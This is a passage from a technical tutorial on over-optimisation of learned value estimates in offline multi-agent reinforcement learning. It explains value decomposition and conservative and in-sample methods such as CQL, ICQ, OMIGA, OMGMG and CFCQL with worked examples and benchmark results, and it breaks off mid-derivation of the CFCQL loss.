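# Over-optimisation of learned objectives in offline multi-agent reinforcement learning

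## Learning team behaviour from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, shifting its choices towards those that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-makers, or agents, together: a fleet of warehouse robots, say, or the units on one side of a video game. In the offline version of the problem the trial and error is already over. Someone has recorded how a group behaved and what reward it earned, and the agents must learn from that fixed record, with no further contact with the environment. (The word has a second use in this field. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses "offline" for any training phase that precedes deployment, usually in a simulator, with no fixed dataset involved.)

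Learning from a fixed dataset is safer and less expensive than learning by trial and error. A half-trained team of vehicles cannot practise on a public road, but logs of past driving are plentiful. However, agents can improve on the logged behaviour only by acting differently, and they must then rely on a learned estimate of what would happen. That estimate is least reliable where the log has little data. Over-optimisation means optimising a policy against a learned estimate past the point where true performance improves. The estimated value then rises while the measured return falls. Most papers use the terms "overestimation" or "extrapolation error", which describe the faulty estimate more than the search that exploits it.

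### Five robots and a log

As an example, suppose five robots carry parcels along a narrow warehouse aisle. Every second, each robot stays put, moves forward or moves back. The *state* is the position of every robot and parcel. Each robot has only a camera pointed at its own stretch of aisle, and what the camera shows is that robot's *observation*. The five simultaneous choices form a *joint action*, and there are 3⁵ = 243 possible joint actions. The team earns one *shared reward*, perhaps +1 for a delivered parcel and a deduction for a collision, with no indication of which robot deserves the credit.

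This set-up is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving between states under each joint action, a reward function, a set of observations for each agent with their probabilities, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. One camera image shows so little that a robot usually does better by basing its choice on its history of observations and actions. The robots' individual policies together make up the joint policy.

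An older controller, the *behaviour policy*, ran the aisle for a year. Each entry in its log holds a state, the joint action taken, the reward and the next state. Real datasets often hold observations as well. The new team has to work out from these entries how good each joint action is in the long run. The standard measure is the *Q-value*, which is the expected sum of future rewards after taking a joint action in a given state and following the policy from then on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered ten seconds from now counts about 0.35 times as much as one delivered immediately.

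No log entry contains a Q-value. Training builds one from the entry's reward and the current estimate for the state that followed:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all joint actions a′ in the next state s′.

This is the *Bellman target*. If the robots earned a reward of 1 and the best joint action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, the target at γ = 0.9 is y = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Training moves Q(s, a) slightly towards y for each step in the log, and goes through the whole log many times. Using one estimate to build the target for another is called *bootstrapping*.

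Q-learning learns only Q-values and acts by choosing the action with the highest one. Finding that maximum becomes impractical when actions are continuous, such as a motor torque, so *actor-critic* methods train two networks. The *critic* estimates Q-values. The *actor* is the policy, which training adjusts towards actions for which the critic's estimates are high. The target then uses the actor's action in s′ instead of maximising over all actions.

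### From one team value to five local choices

A central computer could hold one table or network covering all 243 joint actions, but the robots would need perfect communication to use it. With ten robots, there would be 59,049 joint actions to cover. The usual compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the algorithm may use everything in the log, including the full state and the other robots' actions. Afterwards, each robot acts only on its own history. For continuous actions, a central critic typically guides one actor per robot.

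For discrete actions the common route is *value decomposition*, which builds the team's Q-value out of one value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) use a plain sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Q₅(h₅, a₅),

where hᵢ is robot i's history and aᵢ its action. Training compares only the sum with the Bellman target, so the individual terms need not estimate any particular return, and Amato points out that they are strictly utilities, not values. The gain is in the maximisation. To find the best joint action, each robot takes the best of its own three numbers, which means 15 comparisons in place of 243, and it can do the same after deployment without consulting anyone.

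QMIX replaces the sum with a *mixing network* that combines the five individual values into the team value, Q_tot. The mixing can be nonlinear, and it can depend on the state because a second network (a hypernetwork) generates the mixing weights from the state. These weights cannot be negative, so ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent, which means that raising one robot's value never lowers the team's. The best joint action therefore still consists of each robot's individually best action, a property that researchers call the Individual-Global-Max principle.

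Monotonic mixing cannot represent every pattern of team rewards. For example, two robots meeting at a doorway might earn 5 if one goes and the other waits, 0 if both wait, and −10 if both go and collide. The first robot's better choice is to go if the second waits, but to wait if the second goes. A monotonic mixer, the simplest of which is a sum, cannot represent this because it must rank the first robot's actions in the same order whatever the second does.

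### How over-optimisation arises

Suppose that in some state s′ the log contains many examples of the robots advancing in single file, which has a true value of 10, and that the critic's estimate is roughly correct. The log contains no examples of all five robots reversing at once, which would cause a pile-up and has a true value of −5. Because the critic is a neural network, it still outputs a value for that joint action, say 30.

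An error in the other direction, to −40, would have done little damage, because neither the maximum nor the actor would have picked that action. Maximisation favours actions whose values the critic overestimates over those it underestimates. The policy in s′ therefore switches from single file to reversing, which raises the team's estimated value from 10 to 30 but lowers its actual value from 10 to −5.

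Bootstrapping then causes the critic to learn wrong values even for joint actions that are well documented in the log. A logged joint action that earned nothing and led to s′ should have a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9, but its target is now 0.9 × 30 = 27. One step further back, the target is 24.3 instead of 8.1.

In ordinary online training, the robots would try reversing, crash, and add the crash to their data, but offline training adds no new data. The error can also compound, because a network's values share weights and raising the value of logged actions tends to raise the value of unseen ones too. If every rise of 1 in the logged values raises the unseen value by more than 1/γ, about 1.11 here, each round of training multiplies the error and the estimates grow exponentially.

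Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, bound the total error of a Q-value after round k of training. It is at most the fitting error made in that round plus the discount factor γ times the previous round's largest expected error among the next state's actions. Training reduces the fitting error for logged actions, but does not directly reduce it for out-of-distribution actions, which the dataset contains rarely or never in the state concerned. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the error at such actions extrapolation error, and attributes the failure of standard algorithms to choosing actions by a learned value without regard to its accuracy.

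In the experiment that made this signature familiar, also from the 2019 paper, researchers trained the soft actor-critic algorithm on a fixed set of expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The returns were negative while the learned Q-values were large and positive. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reprints the result and calls the pattern "unlearning", because the return first improves and then drops sharply as training continues. Enlarging the dataset, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not generally prevent the drop. This fits the account above, since more recordings of the same expert mostly repeat actions already in the dataset.

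*Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy team problem much like the aisle. Five agents can each stay, move up or move down, and must reach the middle of three states and remain there. The dataset holds 1,000 samples, all with a reward above 80% of the maximum. When plain QMIX was trained on these samples, its value estimates grew exponentially, far past the highest return any policy could earn, while its performance stayed poor. The dataset makes failure likely because it contains only near-successes, and so no evidence that anything else is bad. The result is still a fair warning, because people who collect data for a team may well keep only the good runs.

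Overestimation harms a policy when the errors are uneven across actions. If every value in a state were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions and the policy would be unchanged, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. In their online experiments on Atari games, scores fell at about the time overestimation set in, so fresh experience does not always correct the errors quickly enough. In the offline Atari tests in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the algorithms with the best scores also had stable value estimates. This is a correlation, though stable estimates are what the mechanism predicts for an algorithm that avoids harmful overestimation.

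### How much can noise explain?

Some overestimation would occur even with perfect coverage, because critics are noisy and maximisation tends to select actions whose estimated values are too high by chance. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls this the maximisation bias, and counts a Q-value as overestimated when it exceeds the true value of acting greedily on the current estimates. Thrun and Schwartz calculated the size of this bias for a simple case in 1993.

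Let all m actions in a state have the same true value, and let the critic's errors be independent and uniform between −e and e. The largest of m independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages m/(m + 1). Stretching that range to run from −e to e gives

−e + 2e · m/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1).

With 3 actions, the maximum estimated value is too high by 0.5e on average. Five robots with 3 actions each have 243 joint actions, and the maximum is then too high by 242/244 of e, or about 0.99e. The Bellman target includes this bias multiplied by γ. The bias is largest when all actions have the same true value, as *Averaged-DQN* (2016) notes. When one action is clearly better than the others, noise seldom changes which action has the highest estimate.

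An 81-fold increase in the number of actions therefore less than doubles the bias, and no further increase can raise it above e. Bootstrapping increases the bias, but it remains bounded. If the same noise enters at every step, the biases add up to γ/(1 − γ) times the one-step figure, or 4.5e for three actions and 8.9e for 243 when γ = 0.9. Normally distributed errors are unbounded, so with them the bias keeps growing with the number of actions, though slowly. The calculation also treats the 243 errors as independent, which they are not under value decomposition. When the joint value is a plain sum of the agents' values, each agent contributes its own bias and the biases add up, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*.

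None of this causes exponential growth while e stays fixed. The larger problem is the size of e, which depends on coverage, the extent to which the dataset contains the states and joint actions that a policy would produce. When an action has many log entries, the sampling error in its target shrinks with the square root of their number, but when it has none, the data place no limit on the error.

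A log can contain many examples of each robot's individual actions but almost none of many joint actions. Suppose that, in a given state, the old controller moved each of five robots forward 90% of the time, kept it still 5% of the time and reversed it 5% of the time, independently of the others. Each robot reversed on about one in 20 visits to that state, so the log has ample evidence about what happens when a single robot reverses. All five reversed together on only about one visit in 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

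### Conservative Q-learning

One response is to lower the value of unsupported actions deliberately. The best-known method is conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It was designed for a single agent, and it trains the critic to minimise

α · ( E_μ Q(s, a) − E_β Q(s, a) ) + ½ · E_D (Q(s, a) − y)².

Here E stands for an average over states in the dataset D. In E_β, the actions are the logged ones, drawn from the behaviour policy β. In E_μ, they come from another distribution μ, which concentrates on actions with high values under the critic or high probability under the current policy.

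The first term is the conservative penalty, scaled by the coefficient α. It lowers the values of actions that are likely under μ and raises the values of actions in the log. Where μ and β agree, the two effects cancel, so a policy that matches the behaviour in the data is not penalised. The second term is ordinary Q-learning, which fits the value of each logged action to its Bellman target y.

If the critic is a simple table, setting the derivative to zero shows what one round of training does to a logged action:

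Q(s, a) = y − α · ( μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 ).

For one robot with α = 0.5, if μ always picks an action that makes up 5% of the log in that state, the ratio is 20 and the value falls 9.5 below its target. If μ always picks the action that makes up 90% of the log, the value falls by about 0.06. In a team, the agents' ratios multiply, so the same penalty becomes far more severe.

Implementations of CQL usually replace the average under μ with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum over actions. The penalty then mostly lowers the value of whichever action currently has the highest value, and its effect on that action weakens as the value falls.

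Kumar and colleagues proved that if μ is the current policy and α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in each logged state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the value of an individual logged action may still be overestimated. The α required shrinks as the log grows. Too large an α suppresses good but rare actions along with bad ones. The person training the agents has to choose α without testing the result in the environment.

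### Datasets, benchmarks and scores

Researchers test these methods in simulators, where they can detect over-optimisation by running the finished policy and measuring its true return. A warehouse operator with only a log would see the estimated return rise but could not check it against the true return. Standard labels on the datasets describe the behaviour policy. The table defines them by the recipes that Shao and colleagues used for StarCraft, except for "random", which has its usual meaning.

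| Label | Source of the data | Typical coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | An untrained policy that acts at random | Many different actions, few successes |
| Medium | A partly trained policy of middling skill | Narrow, with mediocre results |
| Medium-replay | Everything stored during training until the policy reached medium skill | Varied, much of it poor |
| Expert | A fully trained policy | Narrow, with good results |
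| Mixed | Equal parts medium and expert | Two distinct styles of play |

Expert data suit *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the logged actions without estimating values. It is the natural baseline because a method that learns values risks getting them wrong, and has to outperform imitation to justify that risk. Random and medium-replay data leave more room for a value-based method to improve on the logged behaviour.

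Studies often use three families of simulated tasks. In the multi-agent particle environments, simple bodies move on a plane and must, for example, spread out over a set of landmarks (Cooperative Navigation) or catch a fleeing target (Predator-prey). Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot, often HalfCheetah, among several agents that must move it together. In the StarCraft II tasks, each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in opponent. These tasks are named after the units involved. In 2s3z, which counts as easy, two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an identical group, while in 6h_vs_8z, which counts as super hard, six Hydralisks fight eight Zealots.

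Raw returns differ widely between tasks, so papers on the first two families usually report a normalised score:

100 × (S − S_random) / (S_expert − S_random),

where S is the return of the learned policy and the other two are the returns of a random and an expert policy. A score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches the expert. Scores below 0 and above 100 both occur. The label on the data matters a great deal. In the results that Shao and colleagues list for Cooperative Navigation, one method that adds a behaviour-cloning term to an actor-critic algorithm scores 9.8 on random data, 15.4 on medium-replay, 29.3 on medium and 108.3 on expert. For StarCraft the usual measure is the share of test battles won, from 0 to 1.

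## Value errors that grow with the number of agents, and learning only from logged actions

A log of five robots can cover each robot's own actions well and still lack most of their joint actions. In *Believe What You See*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied how these gaps affect a team's learned values. They also proposed Implicit Constraint Q-learning (ICQ), an in-sample learning method, which means it builds its training targets only from actions in the log.

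### A game with two states

The demonstration is a very small game. At each of 100 steps, every agent picks 0 or 1. The team starts in one state, moves to the other as soon as half or fewer of the agents pick 1, and can never return. The best policy is for all agents to pick 0, which earns a reward of 1. Any other behaviour earns nothing.

The dataset consists of 32 trajectories from agents trained with QMIX. Yang and colleagues kept the number of rewarded trajectories the same for each team size so that larger teams would not have worse examples. They compared ICQ with a multi-agent version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), a single-agent method from the 2018 paper that described extrapolation error. In BCQ, a generative network trained on the log generates several actions similar to the logged ones, and a second network adjusts each action within a fixed range. The target uses the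 adjusted action with the highest Q-value.

With four agents, BCQ's value estimates diverged during two million training steps. ICQ's estimates stayed close to the true value with two agents and with four.

Four agents with two actions each have 16 joint actions, and the game has only 32 combinations of state and joint action. The log has 3,200 steps, and random play of that length would have covered nearly all 32 combinations. The gaps in the log presumably arise because trained agents repeat a few joint actions, so the experiment tests the effect of narrow data as much as the effect of a large action space.

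BCQ is vulnerable here because its generator sometimes proposes unfamiliar actions. Suppose each agent has its own generator, and 95% of each generator's proposals are familiar actions. The agents' proposals are then all familiar 90% of the time with two agents, 81% with four and 60% with ten.

### How errors reach the logged actions

Yang and colleagues call a pair of state and joint action *seen* if the log contains it and *unseen* otherwise. A pair's error ε is its true value under a policy π minus the value calculated by treating the log as a complete record of the environment. Some of this error arises at the pair itself, because the log misrepresents what happens next. The rest comes from the errors of the pairs that follow, discounted by γ.

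In a deterministic environment, one log entry is enough to show where a seen pair leads, so seen pairs add no error of their own. Each unseen pair adds a one-step error, and the vector ε_b collects these. This gives two equations:

ε_s = γ (P_ss ε_s + P_su ε_u)

ε_u = γ (P_us ε_s + P_uu ε_u) + ε_b

Here ε_s and ε_u are the errors of seen and unseen pairs. P_su contains the probabilities of moving from a seen pair to an unseen one under π, and the other three matrices do the same for the remaining combinations.

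Let ‖·‖ stand for the largest absolute entry of a vector or the largest row total of a matrix. Each step adds at most ‖ε_b‖, and later steps count for less, so no error can exceed ‖ε_b‖/(1 − γ). Inserting that limit for ε_u in the first equation and solving for ε_s gives the paper's Theorem 1:

‖ε_s‖ ≤ γ‖P_su‖ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ‖P_ss‖)] · ‖ε_b‖

Suppose that every seen pair leads to an unseen pair with the same probability p, and to another seen pair otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the limits are:

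| Probability p of leaving the seen pairs | Largest error at a seen pair, as a multiple of the one-step error | The same limit, as a share of the largest total error at an unseen pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 9% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 91 | 91% |
| 100% | 99 | 99% |

The multiples apply to the one-step error that unseen pairs introduce. An unseen pair's total error can reach 100 times that amount, so errors at seen pairs never exceed the largest error at unseen ones, though they can come close. Even if only 1% of steps lead outside the log, errors at seen pairs may be half as large as those at unseen pairs.

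Yang and colleagues describe the effect as directly proportional to ‖P_su‖, which is roughly true when p is very small. But P_ss changes along with P_su, and here increasing p a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, raises the limit only tenfold.

The number of agents does not appear in the theorem, but it matters because it affects p. Amato accordingly describes the spread of error as depending on the size of the action space relative to the dataset. For example, suppose each agent independently departs from the logged joint action 1% of the time, and any departure produces an unseen pair. Then p is 1% with one agent, 2.0% with two, 3.9% with four and 9.6% with ten. The corresponding limits are 50, 66, 80 and 90 times the one-step error.

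The theorem does not explain why BCQ's values diverged, because the limit it gives is finite whenever ε_b is finite. Yang and colleagues note that ε_b does not stay constant when a neural network estimates the values, since the estimates for unseen pairs can take any value during training. Divergence requires the feedback described earlier between the values of logged and unseen pairs.

### Exponential weights on logged actions

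Using the next joint action that the old team took keeps unseen pairs out of the target, but the learned values then only measure how good the old team was. To value a better policy π from the same log, one can reweight the logged actions so that an action twice as likely under π as under the old team's behaviour policy β counts double. The weight is π(a|s)/β(a|s), but β is usually unknown.

In ICQ, β largely cancels out. The method looks for the policy with the highest expected Q-value, subject to a limit on its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from β. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is infinite if π ever takes an action that β never takes. The solution is

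π*(a|s) = β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the temperature T is higher when the limit is stricter. Dividing by β leaves the weight exp(Q/T)/Z, and the target becomes

y = r + γ · E_β[ exp(Q(s′, a′)/T) / Z(s′) · Q(s′, a′) ].

The average runs over next actions drawn from β, which the log supplies, so the critic never has to value an unseen action.

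Suppose that in state s′ the old team advanced in single file 90% of the time, with a value of 10, and the lead robot waited first the other 10% of the time, with a value of 12. As before, the critic wrongly gives reversing a value of 30, but reversing is not in the log, so it gets no weight at any temperature T. At T = 1, waiting gets a weight e² ≈ 7.4 times that of single file, so its probability rises from 10% to 45%, and the value of the next state is 10.9. At T = 0.5, the probability of waiting is 86% and the value is 11.7.

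As T goes to infinity, all weights become equal, the value falls to the old team's average of 10.2, and the learned policy becomes behaviour cloning. As T goes to zero, all the weight moves to the best logged action and the value approaches 12. This limit is Q-learning with the maximum restricted to logged actions. It can still over-optimise, because a logged action with a single entry may have a value that is too high by chance.

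Yang and colleagues proved that repeated ICQ updates do not end above the best value attainable with the logged actions. They may end below it, by a margin that shrinks as T falls and as expert actions make up more of the log. The margin is also multiplied by the number of actions minus one, which is 2 for one robot with three actions but 242 for the joint actions of five such robots, so the guarantee against undervaluation is much weaker for a team.

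### One policy per agent

The agents must act separately after training, so ICQ assumes that the team's value is a weighted sum:

Q_tot(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(s) Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + b(s), with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the weight on a joint action splits into one factor per agent. Each agent then imitates its own logged actions, weighting each action in proportion to exp(wᵢQᵢ/T). If wᵢ is close to zero, the agent's action hardly affects the estimated team value, and that agent's training reduces to behaviour cloning. The critic still uses complete joint actions from the log.

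Yang and colleagues built StarCraft datasets of 3,000 trajectories per map, drawn equally from three skill levels. ICQ earned higher returns than QMIX, behaviour cloning and team versions of BCQ and CQL on the four maps they plotted. When they replaced ICQ's target with either of two standard estimators but kept its constraint on the policy, the values were wrong and the returns poor, which supports the claim that the target matters. In another variant, without the decomposed policy, the estimated value was below the true value but the returns were still poor, so avoiding overestimation was not enough for good play.

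Later comparisons are less favourable to ICQ. In *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained ICQ and BCQ on 12 other StarCraft datasets. BCQ had the higher average return on six, ICQ on five, and they tied on one. BCQ was ahead on all three datasets for 6h_vs_8z, which has six agents, so its divergence with four agents in the two-state game does not mean that it fails with every larger team. In continuous control, however, ICQ was ahead on nine of 12 multi-agent MuJoCo datasets.

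### Replacing the normalising term

Wang and colleagues identify Z(s) as a weakness of ICQ. Calculating it requires either a learned model of β or an approximation from a mini-batch, the small sample of log entries used in one training step. The entries in a mini-batch mostly come from different states, so an action's weight depends partly on which other states were sampled. Wang and colleagues consider Z(s) especially hard to estimate accurately when actions are continuous.

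Their own method, OMIGA, avoids Z by learning a second quantity for each agent, the state value Vᵢ, which estimates how good the agent's situation is before it acts. The derivation starts from a penalty on the whole team. From each reward it subtracts T · log(π/β), which charges the team for departing from the behaviour policy. The optimal team policy is then β · exp((Q_tot − V_tot)/T). OMIGA builds Q_tot and V_tot from the agents' values using the same weights wᵢ and the same offset b, so

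Q_tot − V_tot = Σ wᵢ (Qᵢ − Vᵢ),

and the team policy again splits into one policy per agent. Each agent's probabilities must add up to 1, which requires the average of exp(wᵢ(Qᵢ − Vᵢ)/T) over its logged actions to equal 1. OMIGA obtains this by choosing Vᵢ to minimise the average of

exp(wᵢ(Qᵢ − Vᵢ)/T) + wᵢVᵢ/T

over the log. Setting the derivative with respect to Vᵢ to zero gives exactly the required condition, so no model of β is necessary. The critic's target is r + γV_tot(s′), which contains no next action at all.

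If we treat the example with values of 10 and 12 as having a single agent with wᵢ = 1, OMIGA at T = 1 gives the next state a value of 10.5, while ICQ gives it 10.9. OMIGA's value is 0.4 lower because it includes a penalty for departing from β.

OMIGA had the highest average return on 22 of the 24 datasets that Wang and colleagues tested, although some of its leads were negligible. On one StarCraft dataset, it scored 19.15 against BCQ's 19.13, with standard deviations of about 0.3. Although training used only logged actions, the results depended on the temperature T. On 6h_vs_8z, a high T worked best and a very low T gave very poor results.

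*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Coupled Value Factorization* (Wang and Zhan, 2023) estimates an in-sample maximum differently. Its method, OMAC, fits Vᵢ by expectile regression, a form of least squares that gives weight τ to errors where Qᵢ is above Vᵢ and 1 − τ to errors where it is below. At τ = 0.5, Vᵢ is the ordinary mean of Qᵢ over the logged actions, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest Qᵢ among them. In the same example, Vᵢ is 10.2 at τ = 0.5, 11 at τ = 0.9 and 11.8 at τ = 0.99.

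Wang and Zhan also tested the methods with less data. On the "good" dataset for 6h_vs_8z, keeping only 10% of the entries reduced OMAC's return by 16%, BCQ's by 19% and ICQ's by 25%. On the "poor" dataset, OMAC's and BCQ's returns each fell by about 22% and ICQ's by 27%. ICQ's return fell more than BCQ's on both datasets, even though ICQ does more to avoid unseen actions in the target, which suggests that these actions are not the main problem with small datasets. Avoiding them does not help when the logged actions have too few entries for accurate estimates.

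### Seen by each agent, unseen by the team

OMAC and OMIGA are in-sample for each agent separately, but the log may not contain every combination of individually logged actions. In the doorway example from the previous section, one robot going while the other waits earns 5, and both going has a value of −10. Suppose the log contains only the two successful combinations. A sum of individual values fits both perfectly if each robot has a value of 5 for going and 0 for waiting. Each robot's best logged action is then to go, so OMAC's V_tot approaches 5 + 5 = 10 as τ approaches 1, which is the estimated value of a collision that is not in the log. With T = 1, OMIGA would give 8.6.

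ICQ's critic would give 5, because it evaluates Q_tot only at joint actions from the log. The other two methods could also avoid the error, since individual values of 2.5 for every action fit the data equally well and give the correct total of 5. The log does not determine which solution the network finds.

Wang and Zhan's proof that OMAC finds the best value the data support does not account for this problem, because its last step treats the combination of every agent's best logged action as a logged joint action. OMIGA's derivation explicitly assumes that β factorises, meaning that the old agents chose independently given their observations. A log that mixes several teams or several stages of training generally breaks this assumption. Even when it holds, a finite log may lack many of the combinations that β could have produced. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential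 Policy Optimization* (Liu et al., 2025) addresses the problem by updating the agents in turn, so that each update accounts for the teammates' new policies and avoids joint actions outside the data.

### Using actions close to the data

In-sample learning can exclude the best action even when its value estimates are accurate. If the log contains motor torques of 0.50 and 0.60 and the best torque is 0.55, restricting the target to logged actions rules out 0.55, although a neural network could probably estimate its value well. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global Moderate Generalization*, argue that in-sample methods are too conservative for this reason, particularly in large or continuous action spaces where the log lacks the best actions. Their method, OMGMG, allows some use of unseen joint actions near the logged ones.

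The theorem describes how a single small training step on a logged joint action a changes the estimated value of a nearby unlogged action ã. Under continuity conditions, the estimate moves roughly as if the network had been trained on ã with its correct target, with a bias proportional to the distance ‖ã − a‖. A network can therefore learn something useful about ã without an example of it, if ã is close enough to a.

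The *neighbourhood condition* defines "close enough". The wider policy must cover every joint action that the behaviour policy covers, and each joint action the wider policy might take must lie within a distance ε_a of a logged one. If this is the Euclidean distance between joint actions, five robots that each change their torque by 0.1 move the joint action by about 0.22, so a fixed ε_a leaves each robot less room to deviate from the logged actions as the team grows.

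Nearby values may still be wrong, and bootstrapping can spread the errors. OMGMG therefore uses a mixed target:

y = r + γ [ λ · E_π Q_tot(s′, a′) + (1 − λ) · V_tot(s′) ].

The first term in the brackets averages over actions from the learned policy, including unseen ones, while V_tot is OMIGA's in-sample value. At λ = 0 the target is fully in-sample, and at λ = 1 it is an ordinary actor-critic target. If the policy's action is wrongly valued at 30 and the in-sample value is correctly 10, then λ = 0.25 gives 15, which reduces the error from 20 to 5.

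Mixing also weakens the feedback between logged and unseen values. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, values grew exponentially when a rise of 1 in the logged values raised the unseen ones by more than 1.11. With λ = 0.25, the threshold increases to 1.44 if V_tot rises by the same amount as the logged values.

In practice, OMGMG's actor maximises the critic's value while a penalty keeps it close to a version of the behaviour policy reweighted towards high-value actions. This penalty is a KL divergence in the opposite direction from ICQ's, and it is large mainly when the actor gives low probability to good logged actions. A policy that follows the reweighted behaviour policy 95% of the time and does anything in the remaining 5% has a divergence of at most about 0.05. The penalty therefore discourages distant actions without measuring their distance from the data or enforcing the neighbourhood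 condition on which the theory relies.

OMGMG had the highest average return on ten of 12 multi-agent MuJoCo datasets, in a comparison that included OMIGA and ComaDICE, another in-sample method. On the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, OMGMG scored 4,423, ComaDICE 2,855 and OMIGA 2,505. On Ant the methods were nearly equal, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the average return in the medium and expert datasets already being close to a practical ceiling. The gains appeared mainly on datasets that left room for improvement, as expected from their argument. The published scores for BCQ, CQL, ICQ and OMIGA match those in Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper after rounding, so Duan and colleagues probably did not rerun all the methods.

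Duan and colleagues also found that raising λ increased the learned values, and that setting it too high could make them diverge. Weakening the penalty on the actor also inflated the estimates and made them more variable. OMGMG therefore brings back some of the risk that in-sample learning removes, and its success depends on two settings that, like CQL's α, are hard to choose from a log alone.

### When nearby actions have similar values

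The case for OMGMG depends on small changes in action having small effects. This is plausible for many motor torques, but less so near a collision. If two robots in the log pass each other with a centimetre to spare, a slightly different steering angle could make them collide. The value could still be continuous there, but change so steeply that the safe neighbourhood is tiny. The log may not show where this happens, since it need not contain any crashes.

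Discrete actions have no natural distance between them, so whether "forward" is closer to "stay" than to "back" depends on the encoding. Under the usual one-hot encoding, which gives each action its own coordinate, changing one agent's action always moves the joint action by √2. An ε_a below √2 therefore admits only logged joint actions, while ε_a = √2 admits every possible change by any single agent, including disastrous ones.

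Duan and colleagues acknowledge that discrete actions make it hard to control the amount of generalisation. They still tested OMGMG on SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft tasks with random unit types and starting positions, where it had the highest average win rate on 11 of 12 datasets. On expert data for the Protoss task, it won 49.4% of battles, compared with 37.5% for OMIGA and 35.0% for behaviour cloning. The theorem does not cover this setting, so the improvement may have another cause, such as an actor that optimises the critic's value directly instead of only imitating weighted actions.

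In the same tests, ICQ had a lower win rate than behaviour cloning on 11 of the 12 datasets. OMIGA beat behaviour cloning on eight. Evidently, keeping unseen actions out of the target does not ensure that learning values works better than behaviour cloning.

### The same error with fresh data

Extrapolation error also affects teams that keep collecting experience. In *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) studied online off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience of earlier policies while gathering more. They found that errors in the Q-value targets, caused mainly by extrapolation, become more severe as the number of agents grows. New experience can correct the false value of a joint action only if the team tries that action, and a large team can try only a small fraction of its joint actions.

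Li and colleagues propose three changes. The first is to include several steps of recorded rewards in each target, which gives less weight to the estimated value at the end, and to adjust that weight during training. The second is to average several Q-value targets, which reduces the influence of any single bad estimate. The third is to restrict how actions are represented, which limits extrapolation. Together, these changes improved performance on both versions of the StarCraft tasks and on Google Research Football, a simulated football game.

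*QSIM* (2026) also modifies the target in online value decomposition, where its theoretical upper bound on overestimation rises with the number of agents. The method averages over joint actions close to the one with the highest estimated value, rather than relying on that action alone, and gives more weight to those more similar to it. The number of joint actions averaged grows only linearly with the number of agents.

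## Penalising one agent's unseen actions at a time

Counterfactual Conservative Q-Learning (CFCQL), from Shao and colleagues, lowers the critic's value estimates for unseen joint actions instead of excluding those actions from the training target.

The case for CFCQL starts with the toy problem with five agents and three states, where plain QMIX's value estimates exploded because nothing kept down the values of joint actions missing from the log. CQL's penalty keeps down the values of unseen actions for a single agent, so the direct remedy is to treat the five agents as one agent, whose action is the joint action, and apply CQL unchanged. Shao and colleagues call this MACQL. They argue that its penalty becomes far too severe as the team grows, and propose CFCQL for that reason.

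### A penalty on the whole joint action

MACQL's critic minimises the CQL loss with joint actions in place of single ones:

α · ( E_μ Q(s, a) − E_β Q(s, a) ) + ½ · E (Q(s, a) − y)²

E_β averages over logged joint actions. In E_μ, every agent draws its own action from a distribution μᵢ that favours high estimated values, and y is the Bellman target as before. The analysis assumes that the behaviour policy factorises, so β(a|s) = β₁(a₁|s) · … · βₙ(aₙ|s). If the critic is a simple table, one round of training then gives

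Q(s, a) = y − α · ( μ₁/β₁ · μ₂/β₂ · … · μₙ/βₙ − 1 ).

In the earlier example with α = 0.5, the penalty lowered the value by 9.5 for a single robot that always picked an action making up 5% of the log. If all five robots do this, the ratio is 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and the value falls by 1.6 million. A penalty of that size rules out almost any new behaviour that involves several robots, good or bad.

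### Changing one action and keeping the rest

CFCQL goes through the agents one at a time. It replaces agent i's action with one from μᵢ, leaves the teammates' logged actions a₋ᵢ as they were, and penalises the value of the resulting joint action. The loss is

α · ( Σᵢ λᵢ E Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − E_β Q(s, a) ) + ½ · E (Q(s, a) − y)²,

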